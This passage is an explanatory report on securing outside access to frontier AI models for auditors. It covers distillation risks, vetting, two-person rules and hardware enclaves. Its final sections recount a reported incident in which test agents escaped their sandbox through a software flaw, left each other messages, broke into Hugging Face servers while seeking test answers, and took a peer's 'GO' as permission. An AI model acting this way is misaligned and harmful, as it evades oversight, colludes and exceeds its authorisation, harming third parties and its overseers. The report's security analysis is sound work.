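which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. This is one reason grey-box access carries more risk than a chat window.

A classic experiment shows that one model's ability can pass to another through its output probabilities, and a checker might see little sign of this. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a large network to read handwritten digits, and it made 67 mistakes on 10,000 test images. A smaller network made 146 mistakes when trained in the ordinary way but only 74 when trained to match the large network's probabilities, which closed about 91% of the gap.

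They then retrained the small network with every image of a 3 removed. After one simple adjustment, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the large network assigned to some of the other digits being 3s. A checker who searched that training set for 3s would have found none and approved it.

Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They trained a second copy of the same model on those lists, and it then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect disappeared when the two models had different origins, so a thief with an unrelated model couldn't use it. The experiment also transferred a preference rather than a skill. Even so, a human checker would probably have found nothing wrong with the numbers.

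Distillation and differencing both defeat a checker who judges outputs one at a time. Withholding one of two tables can prevent differencing, but there may be no single answer whose removal would do much to prevent distillation.

### How much ability distillation transfers

The amount varies widely with the student model and the task. In January 2025, DeepSeek published results for smaller open-weight models it had trained on about 800,000 examples generated with its R1 model. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a difficult American mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. A model of the same size that learned by trial and error, without R1's answers, scored 47%.

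A model can learn some skills from far fewer examples. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained another model of that size on only 1,000 worked solutions written by one of Google's Gemini models. Its score on the same competition rose from 8 out of 30 to 15.

An outbound limit would barely slow this down. If each example takes up a generous 20 kilobytes, the files compare with the weights as follows:

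| What leaves the enclave | Size | Time at 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 worked solutions | 20 MB | 29 minutes |
| 800,000 examples | 16 GB | 16 days |
| The weights of a 1-terabyte model | 1,000 GB | 1,000 days |

Distillation can also fail to reproduce much of a model's ability. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters liked the results because the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style. More careful tests showed that the models had hardly improved on tasks that the training examples barely covered, and that most of the gap in factual knowledge between them and ChatGPT remained.

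These results are compatible. Muennighoff's student model had already learned a lot of mathematics, so the examples may mainly have taught it to work through problems at length. Gudibande's student models lacked the knowledge they needed. Distillation is probably most useful for adding a particular skill to an already strong model, and least useful for building a general-purpose copy from nothing.

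All of these models are old by current standards, and no public study seems to measure how much of a closed frontier model's ability outsiders have obtained this way. The American agencies that accused six Chinese companies of distillation published no measurements either. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft through ordinary queries as medium, based on published research and expert opinion.

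### Query limits and monitoring

A limit on the number of questions per account works poorly when the attacker can open more accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. The average was fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic detected the campaigns, and caught MiniMax's while it was still going on. The number of campaigns it missed is unknown, so this case can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

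Restricting the kind of answers an API gives can work better than restricting how many it gives. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using probabilities the company's API revealed. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The changes clearly worked against this one method, but they also hindered honest researchers who use those probabilities.

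Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers give outside testers access only for a defined task, review the pattern of their questions, and ban them by contract from collecting answers in the way distillation requires. They also recommend watermarking outputs, which might at least help a developer prove that distillation happened. Tom Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on watermarked text leaves traces in the student model, detectable in some conditions even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. A watermark can't remove abilities the student model has already gained, and Hurel and colleagues give no success rates for any of their measures.

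Outbound data is easier to limit in an enclave than on a public service, because the enclave's operators know who the users are and 20 approved auditors can't open 24,000 accounts. But honest work can still produce a dangerous amount of text. If each of the 20 auditors runs 500 automated questions a day for 60 working days, they will have 600,000 answers, not far short of the number DeepSeek used. A reviewer looking for unusual patterns might see only a thorough audit.

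Keeping the transcripts inside the enclave and releasing only the findings would be safer, much as ONS lets the economist work on pupils' records but export only tables. An auditor might export success rates, a written report and 40 sample answers. This fits the SL5 standard's advice to combine results before they leave. Removing the model's step-by-step reasoning would also help, since worked solutions seem to be especially good training material. However, some auditors need to read that reasoning to see whether a model is being deceptive.

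Deciding how many sample answers are too many is harder. For statistics, a method called differential privacy adds random noise to each result and assigns a number to the most that result can reveal about any one person. These numbers add up, so an enclave can stop releasing results when the total reaches a fixed limit. Nobody has a comparable number for how much ability an answer transfers. Counting answers is only a rough substitute, because one thousand examples nearly doubled a score in Muennighoff's experiment, while far more did little for Gudibande's student models on some tasks.

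## Vetting, penalties and hardware enclaves in working access schemes

Data enclaves rely heavily on the honesty of the people they admit. A researcher who leaks records risks losing their career and going to prison, and hardly anyone would gain enough from a leak to justify that risk. Model weights attract thieves with more to gain and less to fear, so a weight enclave needs deeper vetting, or a way for outsiders to study a model without access to its weights. The enclave also has to contain the model, which can be hard. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into another company's servers.

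### What an accredited researcher risks

ONS accreditation mainly tests competence. Nobody asks the economist studying pupils' exam results about debts or relatives abroad.

The US Census Bureau checks researchers more closely. They apply through a website that the main federal statistical agencies share, and for most of the bureau's own data they must show that the project would also benefit the bureau's work. Once the bureau approves a project, it takes the researcher's fingerprints and runs a background check. A foreign citizen must have lived in the US for three of the previous five years. The researcher then swears a lifelong oath of confidentiality and gains "Special Sworn Status", which carries the same criminal penalties that bureau staff face.

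| Law | Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Title 13 of the US Code | Disclosing confidential Census Bureau records | 5 years in prison and a $250,000 fine |
| US Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act | Disclosing records that an agency collected for statistics under a promise of confidentiality | 5 years and $250,000 |
| UK Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 | Disclosing personal information that ONS holds | 2 years and an unlimited fine |
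| UK Digital Economy Act 2017 | Disclosing personal information that public bodies shared for research | 2 years and an unlimited fine |
| UK Data Protection Act 2018 | Identifying people in de-identified data without permission | An unlimited fine |

The last of these covers re-identification even if the culprit never publishes a name. It provides a defence for people who re-identify records to test the protection and promptly report what they find.

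Very few researchers, if any, seem to have been sentenced to prison under these laws. The economist would probably worry more about losing data access, a job and the trust of colleagues.

### Why the threat fails against a state

A threat of punishment should deter someone when

*c* · *F* > *G*

where *c* is the chance of punishment, *F* is what the person would forfeit and *G* is what they would gain. Suppose the economist would forfeit £1 million in future earnings and sees a 10% chance that ONS would find out. The expected loss is £100,000. If a stolen file of pupils' records would fetch £5,000, the economist has a strong reason to behave, even though the theft would probably go unnoticed. (All these figures are invented.)

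Someone working for a foreign state can plan to leave the country before anyone notices. If that cuts the chance of punishment to 1%, their expected loss falls to £10,000, and the state could easily pay them more than that.

Coercion adds another term. If a security service threatens a researcher's parents, refusing also has a cost, *R*, and punishment deters the researcher only when

*c* · *F* > *G* + *R*

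No prison sentence in the table is likely to deter a researcher whose parent's freedom is at stake. The threat of prison can even help the state coercing the researcher, because someone who has handed over one file can't confess without risking prosecution. An enclave could weaken the state's hold by promising leniency to anyone who reports early that they've been approached.

Courts also have little power over people and institutions abroad. In 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial. UK Biobank had contracts with the Chinese hospitals whose staff leaked its data, but it still had to take their word that the copies were gone. The ONS ban on access from outside the UK keeps researchers within reach of a British court, at least while they are using the data.

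Raising the penalties for stealing weights would probably add little, because they are already higher than those for leaking statistics. US law allows up to 10 years in prison for stealing trade secrets, and up to 15 if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. The UK's National Security Act 2023 allows up to 14 for taking trade secrets for a foreign power. Yet Linwei Ding received less than a year for taking Google's AI secrets, after the judge found too little evidence that he intended to help China. Statistics law is simpler to apply, because prosecutors don't have to show whom the leaker meant to benefit. A similar offence for weights might deter careless or greedy visitors but would do little to deter spies.

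### Five levels of vetting

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes that a state will try to recruit or plant insiders. A non-profit task force wrote it with advice from security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, and wants developers to be able to reach SL5 protection by 2028 or 2029. The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels by how close it brings someone to the weights.

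| Level | Background checks | What the person accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A long disclosure form, checked against lawful private sources | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| 3 | The same | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also interviews with the person and their referees | Also giving notice of travel, and needing a second person's approval |
| 5 | The same as level 4 | Also special rules for handling weights, and restrictions after leaving |

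Developers would repeat the checks every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. An ONS accreditation lasts five years.

The disclosure form is based on the one that applicants for US security clearances fill in, and intruders stole those applicants' answers from OPM. A developer that collected such forms would hold named records that help a spy agency choose targets among the people who can access the weights. It would make sense to guard the forms nearly as carefully as the model.

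The task force concedes that private vetting is "inherently limited" and leaves open whether developers need the government's help. A company can ask an applicant about foreign contacts, but it can't check the answer against intelligence files.

Employment law makes vetting harder. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the nature of the inquiry and let the person request the report. That protects ordinary applicants from unfair checks, but it could also show a spy what the investigators know. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum offered AI companies government help with vetting. Officials could then keep the sensitive information to themselves and give the company only a recommendation.

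Excluding foreigners would be simpler but very damaging. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the US in 2023 were born or educated abroad. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners away from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide, including for its own foreign staff, until the department lifted the order on 30 June. Just Security recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct instead, with the deepest checks for the few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards.

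Government vetting would help, but it can also fail. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a top-secret clearance when he posted hundreds of pages of classified material in online chat groups in 2022 and 2023. The prospect of a long prison sentence did not stop him either. He received 15 years, three times the maximum under US statistics law.

### Two people in a sealed room

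The SL5 draft makes up for weak vetting partly by requiring at least two authorised people in the secure areas at all times, so that nobody is alone with the weights. Important operations on the weights also need approval from two people, at least one of them at level 5. Developers could enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between the two approvers.

This works well against a single bad employee but less well against a patient state. Suppose a state has recruited 2 of a developer's 20 level-5 staff, and the developer picks a random pair to work each day. There are 190 possible pairs, so on any given day the chance that both people on duty are spies is 1 in 190. Over 250 working days, the chance that they share at least one shift is

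1 − (189/190)²⁵⁰ ≈ 73%

Rotating staff therefore delays the theft without preventing it, although recruiting two people is much harder and riskier than recruiting one.

The rooms follow the US government's rules for places that hold intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier. The rooms are soundproofed and, where safety rules permit, have no windows. People enter through two interlocking doors that admit one person at a time. Nothing inside may be wireless, and shielding stops outside attackers from picking up the faint radio signals that computers emit. The racks that hold the models need shielding of 100 decibels, which cuts a signal to one ten-billionth of its power.

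An ONS SafePod is much easier to secure than a developer's rooms under the SL5 draft, because it mainly has to stop someone from photographing a screen or reading it over an economist's shoulder. ONS also sets the standard for rooms at other institutions, whereas under the SL5 draft the developer's own security chief would certify the developer's rooms. The task force isn't sure how much assurance that provides.

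Outsiders would find it difficult to work in such a place. Every computer connected to the SL5 network has to be in one of these secure areas, including those in ordinary offices, and anyone below level 5 needs a constant escort. Taken literally, the escort rule would apply to visiting auditors and to most of the developer's own researchers, so a developer that invited 20 auditors might not have enough people to escort them.

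No developer seems to work this way yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that AI will likely be able to automate AI research before developers reach that level.

### Matching safeguards to access

A less demanding approach is to match the safeguards to what each tester can do. Hurel and colleagues tried to do this for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on 39 experts, many of whom took part in three online workshops in late 2025, and rated seven security risks for different types of access. They also rated real-world misuse, which they treat as a possible outcome. A dash means they gave no rating.

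| Risk | Sending prompts | Reading weights and other internals | Changing weights and other internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | – |
| Tampering with the model | – | – | High |
| Getting round its safety training | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen logins | Medium | Medium | Medium |
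| Access that stays open too long | Medium | – | High |
| Outcome: real-world misuse | Medium | Medium | High |

A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that type of access. It doesn't measure how likely the attack is or how much damage it would do.

To guard against theft, Hurel and colleagues recommend keeping the weights in hardware enclaves or other systems that block exports. They would also screen testers, log and review their sessions, and require them by contract to destroy data afterwards. Logins would expire automatically and require a physical key as well as a password. A physical key would have made it harder to borrow a colleague's login, which apparently happened at UK Biobank.

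The ratings suggest that the ability to change a model is most dangerous, but the recommendations cover it least. The list of controls has no separate entry for tampering. The closest measure is "sandboxed fine-tuning", which confines the changes to an isolated system. A developer could also give each tester a separate copy of the model inside the enclave and delete it afterwards, so that the tester's changes could not reach the version customers use.

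Hurel and colleagues argue that every type of access becomes more dangerous when it stays open too long, but they give no rating for people who can read the weights. An auditor whose login still worked a month after the audit would be an obvious risk.

The ratings are expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them "merely indicative". Google supported the project and, as a developer, has an interest in how much access outsiders receive, though RUSI says the paper doesn't necessarily reflect Google's views. The table is most useful as a checklist until someone can compare it with records of what has gone wrong in real evaluations, which Hurel and colleagues also want.

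### A trial with two secrets

A test often involves secrets on both sides. The developer wants to hide the weights, while the tester may want to hide the questions, because a developer that saw them could train its model to pass. Some biology questions may also be dangerous to share.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a trial of one solution. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran the trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. They used GPT-2 in place of a secret model and only five rows of a public biology dataset in place of secret questions.

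Each side first provided a mock version of its asset with the same format but invented contents. A researcher used the mock versions to write the test, then submitted the code with rules about what it could use and who would receive the results. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code without seeing each other's real assets.

The test ran in a hardware enclave on a rented Nvidia H100 chip. The chip measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement with a secret key from the factory, a process called attestation. Each organisation could check the signature to confirm that the enclave would run only the agreed code. The organisations then sent the model and the questions over encrypted connections. The enclave returned the results to the researcher, then shut down and wiped the remaining data.

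The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. Transferring the assets, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the time. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. This is hopeful. By comparison, an ONS project waits a median of 50 working days for approval. But the participants had already agreed to work together and had no real secrets to argue about.

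The trial also let the researcher see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide, and it did not test a large model. Even the largest version of GPT-2 needs only about 3 gigabytes of memory, while an H100 typically has 80. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could then reveal information about the model, even if the messages are encrypted. They leave that problem, along with scheduling and paying for large tests, to future work.

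### Limits of hardware enclaves

The best-known weakness of hardware enclaves is physical attack. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, makers of commercial enclaves don't promise protection against it. In 2025 academic researchers showed that a person with access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secrets from several leading products and fake the signatures that are supposed to prove an enclave is genuine.

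Who can exploit this depends on where the machine is. If it is in the developer's building, the auditor can't tamper with it, so the weights are fairly safe from the auditor. The auditor's secret questions are at more risk, since the developer's staff can reach the hardware. In a cloud company's data centre, neither side has physical access, but both depend on the company's guards and employees. The sealed rooms in the SL5 draft are therefore still necessary even with hardware enclaves.

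Attackers may also learn something without opening the machine, by measuring how long it takes to respond or how much power it uses. Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because it controls the keys behind the signatures. They may need to trust more than one manufacturer, since the SL5 draft notes that the enclave on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on protections in a separate processor. Fixing that would require new hardware, which takes years to design.

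Even a perfect hardware enclave would run a harmful program if both sides approved it, because attestation verifies only which code is running, not whether it is safe. In OpenMined's trial, researchers could use third-party software packages, so a careful reviewer would have had to inspect those too. A few lines hidden in one of them could have copied part of the weights into the results.

### Sending the code to the model

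OpenMined's trial is an example of remote execution, in which researchers send a program to the asset and receive only the results. Data archives have done this for decades. Researchers who use the Luxembourg Income Study, a collection of household surveys from many countries, submit their programs online and get back tables without seeing individual records. OpenSAFELY has researchers write their code using made-up patient data, then runs it on real health records.

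The method suits research where the whole test can be written in advance. A tester could ask a model 10,000 fixed questions and export a score. The auditor testing for political pandering could submit the classifier's code and get back only its accuracy. Researchers can even fine-tune the model, as long as the altered copy stays inside the enclave.

Exploratory research fits much less well. Researchers who study a model's inner workings often notice something odd in one result and change the next experiment. If each change took another 27 minutes of review, 40 changes would take 18 hours. The SL5 draft is even stricter, banning interactive coding inside weight enclaves and requiring developers to test and sign every program first.

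A mock model is also a poor guide to a real one. An invented patient's record can have the same columns as the Kirkwall vet's, and code that works on one will usually work on the other. But a small mock model won't have the unexpected behaviours that an auditor of a frontier model hopes to find. Tests in which a person keeps rewording a request until the model complies are also hard to specify beforehand, because the auditor can't predict how the real model will behave.

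Reviewing the code also lets the developer see what an auditor is looking for. OpenMined's design can hide the questions, but the code may still reveal, for example, that the auditor suspects deception. A government tester with the power to insist on access could perhaps have a neutral party review the code, while an independent researcher probably has to accept review by the developer.

### An asset that can act

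Nothing in a personal record can help a thief get it out of the enclave, but an AI model under test can run programs and look for weaknesses in the system that holds it.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had carried out that month's intrusion at Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test and turned off the filters it uses for customers, to find out the most the models could do.

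The test machines had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software through an internal service that had one. The agents, which were copies of the models working on separate tasks, found a previously unknown flaw in this service and used it to get online. They also left messages for each other there, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they searched for answers to the test and ended up running their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Many already had the answers but kept going because they wrongly inferred that the grading software would also check how they had found them.

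Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and its source was discovered after an OpenAI security alert three days later. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related problem in early July didn't know how serious this behaviour was. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had just described another escape, in which a pre-release model got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub.

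OpenAI's summary doesn't mention any copying of weights, though the agents gained full control of one of its research clusters. The company deactivated and encrypted the research model, restricted access to it, and tightened its controls on weights more generally.

Vetting and criminal penalties have no effect on a model. Requiring a second approval might not help much either if both approvals come from AI agents. During the attack, one agent paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated that as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, but enough others carried on.

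A cap on outgoing data, like the one in the SL5 draft, would slow a model's attempt to send out its own weights, but an attack on another company can require only a few kilobytes of commands. The draft's ban on connections to outside networks would be more useful against such an attack. However, OpenAI's test environment was also supposed to be isolated, and the agents got out through the one service it had left open.

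Monitoring looks more promising. OpenAI says the software it uses to read models' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. In later experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its public models reduced attempts to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both results come from OpenAI, which already knew what to look for. These safeguards also conflict with outside testing, because an auditor who wants to measure a model's full abilities will often ask for them to be off.

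Hardware enclaves hide what is running from the machine's operator, which protects an auditor's questions but could also hide a misbehaving model. An enclave for agents would need an internal monitor that both sides trust, and OpenMined's trial didn't test one. Hurel and colleagues considered only risks that people cause. The SL5 task force counts models that try to copy themselves out as a kind of insider threat, but leaves measures specific to them for a later version.

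The investigation that followed is an example of outside access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two of its staff and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. Remote execution would make this kind of open-ended work very difficult, since the investigators didn't know in advance what they would find.

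OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. By OpenAI's own account, an agent left the first message on 12 May, and the company missed its best chances to act before July. ONS also limits the economist to an approved project, but that project is about schools, whereas OpenAI was limiting an investigation of itself.
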